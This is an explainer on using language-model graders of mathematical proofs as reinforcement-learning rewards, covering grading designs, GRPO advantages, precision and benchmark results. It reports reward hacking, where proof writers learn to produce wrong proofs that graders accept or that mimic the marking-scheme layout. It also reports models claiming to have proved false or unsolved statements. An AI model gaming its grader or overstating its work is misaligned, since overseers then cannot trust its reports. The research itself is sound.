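# Language-model graders of mathematical proofs as training rewards

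## What a proof grader is and how its score trains a model

A proof grader is a language model that reads a mathematical proof written in ordinary language and returns a score. Papers also call it a verifier, a judge or a generative verifier. Since 2025 several laboratories, including the Chinese companies DeepSeek and MiniMax, have used graders to train other models. The model being trained, or proof writer, produces proofs, the grader scores them, and the training procedure adjusts the proof writer to make high-scoring proofs more likely. Nobody checks most of these proofs by hand, so the proof writer learns from the grader's mistakes as well as its correct judgements.

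Training with a proof grader grew out of a simpler method for problems with a numerical answer. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, a rule assigns each output a number called the reward, and training makes outputs with high rewards more frequent. The usual rule for mathematics, given in *Lectures on AI for Mathematics* (2026), is a reward of 1 if the final numerical answer is correct and 0 otherwise. A program finds the answer in the model's output and compares it with the known one.

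### Contests with answers and contests with proofs

The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a school contest run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), suits this rule. It has fifteen questions, and every answer is an integer from 0 to 999. Students who do well go on to the USA Mathematical Olympiad (USAMO), which has six problems over two days and requires a written proof for each.

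The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) sets six problems over two days for national teams of up to six school students. Under the IMO's *Regulations*, each contestant receives a whole number of points out of seven for each problem, so a perfect paper scores 42. Partial progress can earn points, but a seven requires a complete and correct argument. Before the contest, a jury of team leaders approves a marking scheme for each problem. Afterwards, the contestant's own team leaders and a group of coordinators assess the solution separately against that scheme, then agree on a score. Much of the research on proof-writing models has adopted the scale from 0 to 7, but seldom the separate second assessment.

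The William Lowell Putnam Competition, for undergraduates in North America, has twelve problems worth ten points each, according to Northwestern University's *Putnam Competition* page. It is very hard. In 2024, the top score among 3,988 students was 90 out of 120 and the median was 2, according to MAA's *Results of the 85th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*. The best human score the next year was 110, according to MAA's *Results of the 86th William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*.

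### Where answer rewards stop working

Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) name two limits of the final-answer rule in *DeepSeekMath-V2*. A model can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still receive the full reward, and many tasks ask for a proof and have no final answer to compare. The 2025 USAMO had problems that illustrate both limits. Problem 3 asks whether Alice or Bob has a winning strategy in a game, so a model that guessed at random between them would receive the reward half the time. Problem 4 asks for a proof that a point in a triangle construction is the midpoint of a segment, so the conclusion is already in the question.

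Models trained with answer-based rewards can reach right answers through bad reasoning. In *Right Is Not Enough* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), mathematics graduate students read solutions by two such models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, to 146 competition problems with definite answers. The models got 117 answers right (80.1%), but the students judged the reasoning sound in only 39.7% of the solutions, about half of those with a right answer. On the IMO problems in the set, the models got 13 answers right but gave no sound arguments. Typical faults were guessing from examples and assuming what was to be proved.

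Both models had the same kind of training, so these figures measure a gap without showing that the reward caused it. Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, come closer to testing the cause. They trained small models with answer-only rewards on 40 tasks from a collection of puzzles and exercises, and measured the written reasoning before and after. Accuracy rose, but on 19 of the tasks the model's answer came to depend less on its own reasoning, and on 17 it became harder for another model to recover the answer from that reasoning alone. Both measures improved reliably on the tasks where accuracy rose by more than 50 points.

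*Stress-Testing the Reasoning Competence of LLMs With Proofs Under Minimal Formalism* (2026) reports that the gap between right answers and right reasoning is smaller for the best and largest models, which is some evidence that scale helps. Scale does not reduce the other limit, because the rule has nothing to compare when a theorem has no answer.

The best-known early demonstration came from the same 2025 USAMO. In *Proof or Bluff?*, Petrov, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) gave the six problems to eleven reasoning models, four attempts each, and had two experienced olympiad contestants mark every solution. The best model averaged 12.6 points out of 42, and seven of the eleven scored under 5%. Human contestants usually know when they have failed, but the models almost always claimed success, except in two attempts where OpenAI's o3 conceded that it had no rigorous solution. Petrov and colleagues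 also saw what they took to be traces of answer-based training. Models put final answers in boxes where no problem asked for one, and QwQ, having correctly worked out that all even numbers satisfied a condition, boxed the single number 2. They inferred the link to the reward from these outputs and did not train a model to check it.

Those scores are now out of date. *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 USAMO. However, models still often claim to have proved false statements. In a companion test, the same researchers altered 87 statements from recent research papers to make them false, then asked models to prove them. GPT-5.5 avoided claiming a proof in 72% of cases, and the next-best model in 38%.

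### Three ways to grade one proof

If a program cannot check a proof by comparing answers, something has to read it. (The alternative is to have the model write in a formal language such as Lean, which a small program can check.) Graders read proofs in three main ways, and a short example shows how they differ. The theorem is that if n is odd, then n² − 1 is divisible by 8. A proof writer offers this:

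1. Since n is odd, write n = 2k + 1 for some integer k.
2. Then n² − 1 = 4k² + 4k = 4k(k + 1).
3. Since k is even, k(k + 1) is even.
4. So 4k(k + 1) is a multiple of 8, which proves the theorem.

The theorem is true and every formula is right, but step 3 is false. For example, when n = 3, k is 1. The correct reason is that k and k + 1 are consecutive, so one of them is even. As written, the proof covers only half of the odd numbers (1, 5, 9 and so on).

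In whole-proof grading, the grader reads all four lines and returns one judgement. A weak grader may well pass this proof, because the algebra is right and the conclusion is true. The grader usually works from a rubric, a written set of criteria, and a general rubric is the same for every problem. Shao and colleagues use a general rubric with three scores: 1 for a complete and rigorous proof, 0.5 for sound overall logic with minor errors or omitted details, and 0 for fatal errors or critical gaps. The example could get 0.5 because one line would repair it, or 0 because that line is the only hard part of the theorem.

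Step-level grading judges each step separately and then combines the judgements. Guo and colleagues use the strict rule that a solution is correct only if every step follows from the problem and the steps before it. If steps 1, 2 and 4 pass but step 3 fails, the proof fails, and the grader has also located the error. However, one mistaken objection is enough to fail a sound proof, and a longer proof gives more room for such mistakes.

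A marking scheme is a rubric written for one problem, often with the help of a known correct proof, called a reference solution. For the example, it might give 1 point for writing n as 2k + 1, 2 points for reaching 4k(k + 1), 3 points for showing that k(k + 1) is even for every k, and 1 point for a conclusion that follows from all three steps. The flawed proof would then earn 3 out of 7. Petrov and colleagues give a real scheme for the first problem of the 2025 USAMO, with 1, 3, 2 and 1 points for its four stages.

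Partial credit lets a marking scheme distinguish a nearly correct proof from a worthless one. But a scheme based on one solution may not suit another. For example, the theorem also has a proof by cases. An odd number leaves remainder 1, 3, 5 or 7 on division by 8, and the square of each leaves remainder 1. That proof is complete, but it earns none of the first six points above if the grader applies the scheme literally. The human markers in *Proof or Bluff?* gave such solutions points where they thought it appropriate, and a language model needs an instruction to do the same.

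### From a score to a training signal

A score does nothing by itself until a training algorithm turns it into a change in the proof writer. DeepSeekMath-V2 uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), and MiniMax uses a variant. The proof writer makes several attempts at the same problem, the grader scores each, and the algorithm compares every attempt with the rest of its group. *Reinforce to Learn, Elect to Reason* (2026) and Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *MaxProof*, the report on MiniMax's M3 model, define the comparison by the same formula:

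A_i = (R_i − mean) / (standard deviation + ε)

R_i is the reward of attempt i, the mean and standard deviation are those of the group's rewards, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. Training makes the text of attempt i more likely if its advantage, A_i, is positive and less likely if it is negative, in proportion to the advantage's size. GRPO also clips each update and penalises drift from a fixed reference model, to limit how much a single batch can change the proof writer.

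Suppose the proof writer makes four attempts at the divisibility theorem and all four are wrong. The grader rejects three of them but passes the proof above, so the scores are 1, 0, 0, 0. The mean is 0.25, and the standard deviation is the square root of (0.75² + 3 × 0.25²) / 4, which is about 0.433. The accepted proof gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433, about +1.73, and the other three get −0.25 / 0.433, about −0.58 each. Training therefore reinforces a wrong proof. Every word of an attempt gets the same advantage, so training reinforces the phrase "since k is even" as strongly as the correct algebra before it. The calculation would be the same if the accepted proof were right.

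A false acceptance is a wrong proof that the grader scores as correct, and a false rejection is a correct proof that it scores as wrong. The two errors affect training differently. Had the grader caught all four wrong proofs, every score and every advantage would be 0, and the model would learn nothing from the group, which *RePO* (2025) lists as a limitation of GRPO. The only loss would be the wasted computation. A false rejection often does no more harm than that. Chen and colleagues therefore accept more false rejections in their grader, arguing that a rejection usually discards one candidate among many. But a false rejection can also train the model against a correct argument. If the grader accepts one proof out of four and wrongly rejects another, the rejected proof gets an advantage of −0.58, so training pushes against it a third as hard as it pushes toward the accepted one.

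Under this formula, when the grader accepts exactly one proof in a group of G, that proof's advantage is the square root of G − 1, or about 3.9 for a group of sixteen. The largest advantages therefore go to lone acceptances on hard problems, which are the acceptances most likely to be mistakes. The advantages also don't depend on the absolute level of the scores. On the seven-point scale, a group with scores 6, 5, 5, 5 yields practically the same advantages as one with 7, 0, 0, 0, so a random one-point variation in the grader's scores can count as much as the difference between a proof and no proof.

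### Precision and base rates

How likely is an accepted proof to be a mistake? The answer is a number called precision, the share of accepted proofs that are correct. It depends on the grader and also on the base rate, the share of correct proofs among everything the grader reads. Take a grader that accepts 95% of correct proofs and 10% of wrong ones, and give it 2,000 proofs from a proof writer that succeeds 5% of the time:

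| | Correct proofs | Wrong proofs | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader accepts | 95 | 190 | 285 |
| Grader rejects | 5 | 1,710 | 1,715 |
| All | 100 | 1,900 | 2,000 |

The grader's verdict is right on 1,805 of the 2,000 proofs, an accuracy of about 90%, but only 95 of the 285 proofs it accepts are correct. If half of the 2,000 proofs were correct, about 90% of the proofs it accepted would be correct. A good result on a balanced test set is therefore weak evidence of how well a grader will work in training on hard problems.

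Accepting more of the correct proofs hardly raises precision. If 5% of proofs are correct, a grader that accepted all 100 correct proofs and 10% of the wrong ones would have a precision of 34%. To reach 90%, it would have to accept only about 0.6% of the wrong ones.

*Scaling Generative Verifiers For Natural Language Mathematical Proof Verification And Selection* (Mahdavi, Kisacanin and colleagues, 2025) reports an extreme case in which GPT-5 graded 48 proofs, all of them wrong, and accepted 7. It was right on 41 verdicts, but its precision was zero because none of the proofs it accepted was correct. Precision figures from different papers are not always comparable. Guo and colleagues treat flawed solutions as the class to detect, so their precision is the share of rejected solutions that are flawed.

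The 10% in the example also depends on which wrong proofs the proof writer currently produces, and training changes those. Each false acceptance makes similar proofs more frequent, so more of the proofs contain errors that the grader misses. Suppose that the proof writer still succeeds 5% of the time, but its wrong proofs have changed so that the grader accepts 30% of them. The grader now accepts 665 proofs out of 2,000, up from 285, and only one in seven accepted proofs is correct. The average score has more than doubled, but the number of correct proofs has not increased. A rise in the grader's score without a matching rise in correctness is called reward hacking.

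## ProofGrader: scoring a proof out of seven against a marking scheme

To measure graders' mistakes, Ma, Cojocaru and colleagues collected 435 expert-scored proofs in a dataset called ProofBench, described in *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025). They tested many grader designs on it and named the best one ProofGrader. It reads a whole proof and gives it 0 to 7 points against a marking scheme. Similar grading later supplied the training reward for *QED-Nano* (2026), a small proof-writing model.

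### The proofs and the experts

ProofBench has 145 problems from the 2022 to 2025 exams of six competitions: 36 from the Putnam, 24 each from the IMO and the USAMO, 23 from the European Girls' Mathematical Olympiad, 20 from the Asian Pacific Mathematics Olympiad (APMO), and 18 from the tests that select the US team for the IMO. OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1 each wrote one proof per problem. Ma and colleagues report a mean score of 2.38 out of 7 and a median of 1.

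Three experts from a team of five, all with Putnam or national olympiad experience, scored the proofs. They had the problem, known correct solutions and a marking scheme. They could also look at an AI model's judgement, which may have moved some of their scores closer to the model's. A second expert independently scored 41% of the proofs, and for 87.5% of these the two scores were within one point. When the scores were further apart, the experts discussed the proof until they agreed on a band (0, 1–3, 4–6 or 7) and then on a score.

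### How a model writes a marking scheme

Gemini 2.5 Pro, rather than experts, wrote the ProofBench schemes from each problem and its known solutions. It used a format that Ma and colleagues took from Evan Chen, who publishes marking schemes for an American olympiad. Each scheme has checkpoints that add up to seven points, with at least four for the main idea and at most three for routine work. It also lists arguments that earn no points, such as restating the problem, and deductions for likely mistakes. The grader applies only the largest deduction.

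The scheme for Problem 2 of the 2025 USAMO shows how this works. The problem asks for a proof that a certain kind of polynomial has a root that is not a real number. The checkpoints are:

- 1 point for reducing the problem to its simplest case;
- 2 points for showing that two related polynomials have a zero coefficient in the same position;
- 2 points for deducing that a smaller polynomial has two zero coefficients in a row;
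- 2 points for proving a lemma, that such a polynomial cannot have all its roots real and distinct (1 point for a partial proof).

Suppose a proof gets the first three steps right but makes a mistake in the lemma. The checkpoints give 1 + 2 + 2 + 1 = 6, but a deduction caps the score at 5 if the lemma is flawed, so the proof gets 5. A proof that stops after the second checkpoint gets 3, and one that only tries examples gets 0.

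Two experts rated 36 generated schemes from 0 to 3, and both gave 35 of them a 2 or a 3. In the final dataset, the experts judged about 85% of the schemes reasonable and of high quality. Their most serious complaint was that many schemes gave points for merely stating a lemma or formula. They also noticed that partial credit tended to follow the official solution step by step. For one olympiad problem, Chen's own scheme instead gave credit according to the strength of the bound the contestant proved, by whatever method.

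The method also needs a reference solution, which is available for past competition problems but not for new theorems. According to *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?* (2026), writing a good marking scheme without a reference solution remains an open problem.

### Proofs that take another route

The USAMO scheme gives full marks for the lemma whether the proof uses Rolle's theorem or Descartes' rule of signs, because the reference solution contains both. Generated schemes can include parallel chains of checkpoints like these, and the grader counts only the highest-scoring chain. Proofs that take an approach missing from the scheme need a different rule.

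MathArena is an evaluation platform run by researchers at ETH Zurich and the Bulgarian institute INSAIT. Its judge prompt, which *Beyond Benchmarks* prints in full, has such a rule. The judge should put mathematical validity first, then any constraints in the problem, and treat the marking scheme as advice. If a proof uses a different valid method, the judge should "map its steps to equivalent rubric checkpoints", meaning checkpoints with the same logical role. The rule comes almost word for word from ProofGrader's prompt.

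The proof by cases that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n earns at most 1 point out of 7 if a judge applies the scheme for the algebraic proof literally. With the mapping rule, the judge can match the list of remainders mod 8 (1, 3, 5 and 7) to the first checkpoint, writing n as 2k + 1, since both describe every odd number. The four squarings satisfy the next two checkpoints, which are worth five points, so the proof gets 7. If the proof omitted the remainder 7, the judge would have to decide how many of those five points to deduct without guidance from the scheme.

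Partial credit is hard for models because a grader that can solve a problem by one method may still be unable to tell how far a proof got by another, as *RefGrader* (2025), a study of Gemini 2.5 Pro as a grader, notes. *RefGrader* gives the grader several reference solutions, sorts them by approach, matches each proof to the approach it follows, and supplies a separate marking scheme for each approach. *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces* (2026) adopts the same protocol. Human graders also need instructions about alternative approaches. The 48 experts who marked university-level proofs for *QEDBENCH* (2026) were explicitly told to give full credit to any logically complete proof, whatever its approach.

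The mapping rule saved MathArena's researchers little work. They had Gemini 3.1 Pro write the schemes for the 2026 USAMO, then had to revise most of them by hand because some excluded even small variations on a valid approach. Small wording problems often misled the judges and were a major source of disagreement with the human scores. The researchers used the lowest score from three judges made by different companies as the final score, because in their experience model judges are too generous.

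### Average error and bias

Ma and colleagues compare graders mainly by mean absolute error (MAE), the average distance between the grader's score and the experts'. Bias is the average of the same differences with their signs kept, so a positive bias means the grader is generous on average. Positive and negative errors cancel, so the bias can be zero even when the errors are large. Suppose experts give three proofs 0, 3 and 7 and a grader gives them 2, 3 and 6. The errors are +2, 0 and −1, so the MAE is 3/3 = 1 and the bias is 1/3.

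For scale, a grader that gave every ProofBench proof a 0 would have an MAE of 2.38, the mean expert score.

### What each design choice changed

This table gives the MAE of six models as graders, depending on what they saw besides the problem and the proof:

| Grader model | Nothing else | Reference solution | Marking scheme | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 1.68 | 1.33 | 1.07 | 0.96 |
| GPT-5 | 1.71 | 1.40 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
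| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 2.11 | 1.91 | 1.14 | 1.34 |
| o4-mini | 1.91 | 1.50 | 1.23 | 1.37 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 2.84 | 2.74 | 1.30 | 1.36 |
| GPT-4o | 3.00 | 2.37 | 1.83 | 2.20 |

Without a scheme or reference solution, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-4o did worse than a grader that always answers 0. Ma and colleagues conclude that the choice of model matters much more than the material it is given, but the difference looks smaller in the table. A marking scheme more than halved DeepSeek-R1's error, to below o3's error without one.

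Without a reference solution or marking scheme, all six models graded too generously, with biases from +0.92 (o3) to +2.61 (GPT-4o). They were most generous to bad proofs. On proofs worth 0 to 2 points, o3 gave about 1.7 points too many. One of o3's own proofs, for a 2022 Putnam problem, relied on an inequality that fails for some numbers. Grading without the reference solution and scheme, o3 called the proof essentially correct and gave it 7. With them, it found the false inequality and gave the proof 1. Ma and colleagues read the 20 proofs on which the two versions of the grader disagreed most, and found that 80% were well presented but wrong in their basic logic.

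A reference solution helped every model that had no marking scheme, but adding one to the scheme increased the error for five of the six. The instructions probably explain this, since graders with only the scheme had to follow it exactly, while graders with both could treat the scheme as guidance. When Ma and colleagues gave o3, Gemini and o4-mini both documents with strict instructions, the errors were 1.10, 1.23 and 1.27, close to their errors with the scheme alone. So the reference solution seems to add little once the grader has a scheme. The strongest grader, o3, did better with flexible instructions, while Gemini and o4-mini did better with strict ones.

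Splitting the grading into stages had little effect. In one version, the grader gave a pass/fail verdict with a list of errors before giving a score, which lowered o4-mini's error from 1.37 to 1.25 but raised o3's from 0.96 to 1.07. Asking the grader to criticise its own assessment and then decide again changed the error by about 0.05 or less.

Combining scores from repeated grading helped slightly. Five runs of o3 had an average MAE of 0.981, while the median of their scores had an MAE of 0.926. Noisier graders gain more from repetition. In *Splicing Hints into Reasoning Traces*, the correlation between a small model's scores and human scores on 90 proofs rose from 0.56 for one run to 0.73 for the mean of five.

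ProofGrader is therefore o3 given the reference solution, the marking scheme and flexible instructions, with the median of five runs as the score. Its bias is nearly zero (+0.008), and 77.7% of its scores are within one point of the experts', compared with 87.5% for a second expert. The 95% confidence interval on o3's single-run error is ±0.12, so the smaller differences between designs may be noise. Ma and colleagues chose this design on the same proofs they used to report its error, which tends to understate the error.

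A bigger reservation is that ProofGrader used the same marking schemes as the experts. When Ma and colleagues had Gemini write new schemes with the same prompt, o3's single-run error rose from 0.96 to 1.16, and with schemes written by o3 it was 1.20. No expert scores the proofs in training, so the grader has no expert's scheme to match, and about 1.2 is the fairer estimate of its single-run error there.

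### What an error of one point does to a reward

Whether such an error matters depends on the other proofs in the group. Say four attempts at a problem deserve 7, 1, 0 and 0, and the grader gives them 6, 2, 1 and 0. Three scores are off by a point, for an average error of 0.75. GRPO's formula for comparing attempts turns the grader's scores into advantages of +1.65, −0.11, −0.55 and −0.99. The true scores would give +1.71, −0.34, −0.69 and −0.69. Training reinforces the correct proof almost equally in both cases.

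If all four attempts deserve 0 and the grader gives them 2, 1, 0 and 0, the average error is again 0.75, but the advantages are +1.51, +0.30, −0.90 and −0.90, when they should all be zero. The model learns to write more proofs like the one that got the undeserved 2. Groups like this are common on hard problems.

The MAE also depends on which proofs are graded. Ma and colleagues tested ProofGrader on proofs by two much weaker models, and its MAE fell to 0.43. These proofs were easier to grade, but over 70% of them deserved 0, so a grader that always gave 0 would have had an MAE of only about 0.85. On the same proofs, o3 without a marking scheme had an MAE of 1.76.

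ProofGrader scored 10.8% of the ProofBench proofs more than one point too high and 12.2% more than one point too low. A proof writer trained on these scores could learn to trigger the overly high ones. ProofGrader gave high scores to proofs laid out like the marking scheme, with the expected sections and lemmas, even when the central claim was false. It also treated fatal errors as missing detail. In one APMO proof, DeepSeek-R1 relied on the false claim that a certain function is never negative, which invalidates the argument, but ProofGrader still gave partial credit. The overly harsh errors included subtracting points twice for one flaw and penalising a false start that the proof writer had abandoned before finding a correct proof.

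A grader may also be biased towards proofs written by the same model. Gemini's scores were on average 1.42 points too high for Gemini's proofs and 0.09 too low for o3's. DeepSeek-R1 also scored its own proofs too high, by 0.99 points, but o3 did not. Laboratories that use one model as both grader and proof writer should check for this bias.

### Partial scores or pass and fail

A grader that can only pass or fail a proof must reject nearly correct ones. Problem 4 of the 2025 IMO starts with a positive integer and repeatedly replaces it with the sum of its three largest proper divisors (divisors other than the number itself). It asks which starting numbers let the process continue forever. Starting from 72 gives 36 + 24 + 18 = 78, and 78 gives 39 + 26 + 13 = 78, so the sequence stays at 78. But 12 gives 6 + 4 + 3 = 13, which is prime, so the process stops.

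Experts gave one model's proof 6 out of 7, as did a grader using the seven-point scale. In its assessment, the proof verified its starting numbers, showed that every term must be a multiple of 6, and correctly analysed how the sequence moves, with only a minor arithmetic slip. A pass/fail grader rejected the same proof after finding an incorrect inequality and a false auxiliary claim.

The rejection is defensible because the proof contains false statements, but it hurts training. If the other three attempts in the group are worthless, a pass/fail reward gives four zeros and the model learns nothing. Scores of 6, 0, 0 and 0 give the good attempt an advantage of +1.73. A perfect proof in its place would get the same advantage, so training reinforces the false statements along with the good ideas. Partial scores therefore help most when the group contains no better attempt.

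Ma and colleagues tested how well each kind of grader picks the best of several proofs. o3 wrote 16 proofs for each of 29 problems from 2025, and experts scored all 464. The proofs that ProofGrader picked averaged 4.14 points, and those that a simple pass/fail grader picked averaged 2.48. Always picking the best proof would have averaged 4.62. The graders differed in more than their scale, since ProofGrader also had a marking scheme and five runs, while the pass/fail graders never saw a scheme.

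Mahdavi and colleagues repeated the test on the same 29 problems and on 60 others, with 32 judgements per proof, and found no consistent advantage for the seven-point scale. This may be because averaging 32 pass/fail votes also produces a fine-grained score, so that a proof with 20 passes ranks above one with 5. The seven-point graders were still better at identifying the best of several wrong proofs.

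### Do marking schemes help?

Mahdavi and colleagues, mostly at NVIDIA, also concluded in November 2025 that adding a marking scheme does not substantially improve how well graders judge proofs. They asked graders for a pass/fail verdict and reported F1, a score out of 100 that is high only if the grader accepts most correct proofs and few wrong ones. They used 204 proofs from 2025 competitions, mostly collected by MathArena, and 429 from ProofBench, counting a score of 6 or 7 as correct.

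| Grader and proofs | F1 without scheme | F1 with scheme |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B, MathArena proofs | 37.2 | 39.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, MathArena proofs | 63.1 | 61.4 |
| Qwen3-30B, ProofBench proofs | 54.8 | 70.8 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, ProofBench proofs | 76.0 | 79.9 |

The marking schemes made almost no difference on the MathArena proofs. On the ProofBench proofs they helped both models, and the weaker one a great deal, which agrees with Ma and colleagues. The disagreement is therefore mainly about whether ProofBench results carry over to other proofs.

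The schemes also raised precision on problems with a final answer, from 60% to 92% for Qwen3-30B and from 86% to nearly 100% for GPT-OSS-120B. But the scheme for these problems was just the correct answer, so the grader only had to compare two answers. These gains are therefore not evidence about how well the schemes work for proofs.

Mahdavi and colleagues then trained Qwen3-30B to grade, using about 3,000 proofs that humans had marked. On the MathArena proofs, the version trained and tested without marking schemes had an F1 of 68.8, and the version trained and tested with them had 56.7. A mixed version, trained without schemes but given one at test time, did best at 73.4. On the ProofBench proofs, the version trained with schemes scored higher than the mixed version, 76.5 to 70.2. The mixed version had the highest precision of any Qwen3-30B grader on both sets (60% on MathArena and 87%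 on ProofBench), and precision matters more for a reward. However, it rejected 41% of the correct ProofBench proofs. The mixed version may have done well because a grader trained with schemes learns to look for the expected steps, while one trained without them has to learn to look for errors.

Several differences could explain why the two teams disagree. Ma and colleagues asked for a score out of seven, and the score a partial proof deserves depends on how the experts divided up the points. A pass/fail grader only has to judge whether the proof is complete. The shared schemes probably also raised the ProofBench results, but they can't be the only explanation, since the MathArena proofs came with MathArena's own schemes.

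Weak graders seem to gain most from outside help because they can't solve the problems themselves. *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs* (2026) supports this for reference solutions. Cheap models given a reference solution were as accurate as the best models at pass/fail grading of olympiad proofs, while earlier work without reference solutions had found cheap models about 10% behind.

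On the MathArena proofs, the strictness of the instructions mattered far more than the marking scheme. With a fairly lenient prompt, only 23% of the proofs that Qwen3-30B accepted were correct, and adding a scheme raised that to 24%. Requiring rigorous justification for every step instead, with no scheme, raised it to 58%. Mahdavi and colleagues also report that GPT-5 still accepted wrong proofs of two hard USAMO problems when given a reference solution. A laboratory that rewards partial progress therefore has good reason to use marking schemes, but one that rewards only complete proofs may gain more from a stricter grader.

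## Grading a proof step by step

Having a grader judge every step of a proof separately can make it stricter. ParaStepVerifier, which Guo and colleagues built in 2025, is a typical step-level grader.

A program first splits the solution where the proof writer began a new step, and joins very short pieces to the next one. The grader then gets a separate request for each step, containing the problem and the whole solution. It can see where the argument is heading, but it must decide whether the step follows from the problem and the earlier steps alone. The request also lists the kinds of fault that the human markers had recorded, except calculation errors. The solution passes only if every step passes. Because the requests can run at the same time, grading the test set with QwQ-32B took 9.9 hours, compared with 8.0 for whole-proof grading. It cost about 2.6 times as much, even though the solutions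 averaged only five steps.

### What the all-steps rule costs

Suppose a grader wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps and catches a false step 70% of the time. A correct 30-step proof then passes with probability 0.98³⁰, or about 0.55. A proof with one false step passes if the grader misses that step and accepts the other 29, which has probability 0.3 × 0.98²⁹, or about 0.17.

| Steps in the proof | Correct proof passes | Proof with one false step passes |
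|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.28 |
| 10 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| 30 | 0.55 | 0.17 |
| 60 | 0.30 | 0.09 |

The pass rates in the two columns fall in proportion, so at every length a correct proof is about 3.3 times as likely to pass as a proof with one false step. False alarms therefore make the grader reject more proofs without making an accepted proof more likely to be correct. Precision improves only if the grader catches more of the false steps or if the wrong proofs contain several. A 30-step proof with three false steps would pass less than 2% of the time.

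The calculation assumes that the grader's mistakes are independent, so it probably underestimates how many correct proofs pass. A grader that misreads a definition will mark every step that uses it as wrong, so its false alarms will cluster in some proofs and be absent from others.

### Two experiments that disagree

Mahdavi and colleagues tested step-level grading with GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, on the 429 ProofBench proofs. One prompt had the model mark where each step ended. A second prompt, repeated for every step, highlighted one step and asked whether it was correct. The grader accepted a proof only if all its steps passed. Recall in this table is the share of correct proofs that the grader accepted:

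| | Whole proof | Step by step |
|---|---|---|
| Precision | 73.6% | 89.4% |
| Recall | 78.5% | 36.4% |
| F1 | 76.0 | 51.7 |
| Accuracy | 89.1% | 85.1% |

They concluded that step-level grading does not help, and attributed this to the strict all-steps rule, which rejected too many correct proofs. The result looks better for a training reward. The percentages imply that about 94 of the 429 proofs were correct. Whole-proof grading accepted about 74 of these and 26 wrong proofs, while step-level grading accepted about 34 correct proofs and only 4 wrong ones. If just 5% of the proofs were correct and the error rates stayed the same, 61% of the proofs accepted by the step-level grader would be correct, compared with 34% for the whole-proof grader. However, nearly two thirds of the correct proofs would get no reward, and some of them would count as failures in comparison with an accepted proof.

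But a strict prompt for grading the whole proof may make the grader just as strict without a separate request for each step. With such a prompt, the same model had a precision of 95% and a recall of 26% on the same proofs. Splitting the proof seems to have traded recall for precision, as the stricter wording did. Some of the lost recall may also come from the labels, since proofs with 6 points out of 7 count as correct here and usually contain a small flaw that a step-level grader ought to find.

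Guo and colleagues, by contrast, reported large gains. They used the 204 competition problems in their own dataset and compared three ways of grading. These are the F1 scores:

| Grader model | Whole proof | Whole proof, with list of faults | Step by step, with list of faults |
|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 52.9 | 66.7 | 74.3 |
| o1-mini | 60.8 | 65.2 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3-32B | 62.8 | 77.1 | 82.6 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 75.9 | 82.8 | 83.4 |

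The list of faults alone accounted for more than half of the gain for three of the four models. Splitting the proof into steps added 6 to 8 points for the three weaker graders and less than 1 for Gemini 2.0 Flash, the strongest.

Much of the remaining disagreement comes from the metric. Guo and colleagues computed F1 for finding flawed solutions, which only lightly penalises a grader that rejects too much. Among the 146 problems with definite answers, where 60% of the solutions were unsound, a grader that rejected every solution would have an F1 of about 75. Recomputing Mahdavi and colleagues' results in the same way gives an F1 of about 93 for whole-proof grading and 91 for step-level grading, so the drop between the two shrinks from 24 points to 2.

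At a 2% false-alarm rate per step, a correct five-step solution still passes 90% of the time, but longer correct solutions pass less often. Guo and colleagues reported that the advantage of step-level grading grew on solutions with more than nine steps, but their F1 scores there are simple fractions such as 2/3, 6/7 and 8/9, which suggests that very few solutions were that long. Step-level grading probably helps most when the grader is weak and lenient and the proofs are short.

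### Testing graders on individual steps

Neither experiment measured how often a grader is right about a single step. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) at Salesforce built a benchmark, *Hard2Verify*, to measure this. They had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 write step-by-step solutions to 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the IMO and the Putnam. After discarding unsuitable solutions, they had 200, with 1,860 steps in total. Mathematicians, most with graduate training, spent more than 500 hours labelling the steps, and each label went through three rounds of review. They marked 1,080 steps correct and 780 incorrect.

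A step counts as incorrect if it contains a mistake, lacks justification or depends on an earlier mistake. Step 4 of the flawed proof that n² − 1 is divisible by 8 for every odd n would pass under Guo and colleagues' rule, but it is incorrect under this one because it depends on step 3, which is false. It is hard to get a whole solution right under this rule. More than half of Claude Sonnet 4's steps were correct, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were correct throughout.

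The graders had three tasks: label every step, judge the whole solution (which fails if the grader marks any step wrong), and find the first error. The score is a balanced F1, which combines the share of correct items that the grader accepts with the share of incorrect items that it rejects. A grader that accepts everything scores 0, and one that guesses at random scores 50. These are five of the 29 graders that Pandit and colleagues tested:

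| Grader | Every step | Whole solution | First error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 85.8 | 89.5 | 69.7 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 83.1 | 85.5 | 52.5 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 74.6 | 83.7 | 60.6 |
| Qwen3-30B | 61.9 | 71.0 | 50.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 18.4 | 28.2 | 2.5 |

GPT-5 had the best score on all three tasks. Its score for finding the first error rose to 75.7 when Pandit and colleagues had it label every step and took the first one it rejected. Judging a whole solution is easier than judging its steps because the grader can correctly reject a wrong solution even if the fault it finds is not the real one. So a verdict can be right while the step labels behind it are wrong, which matters if those labels are to serve as rewards.

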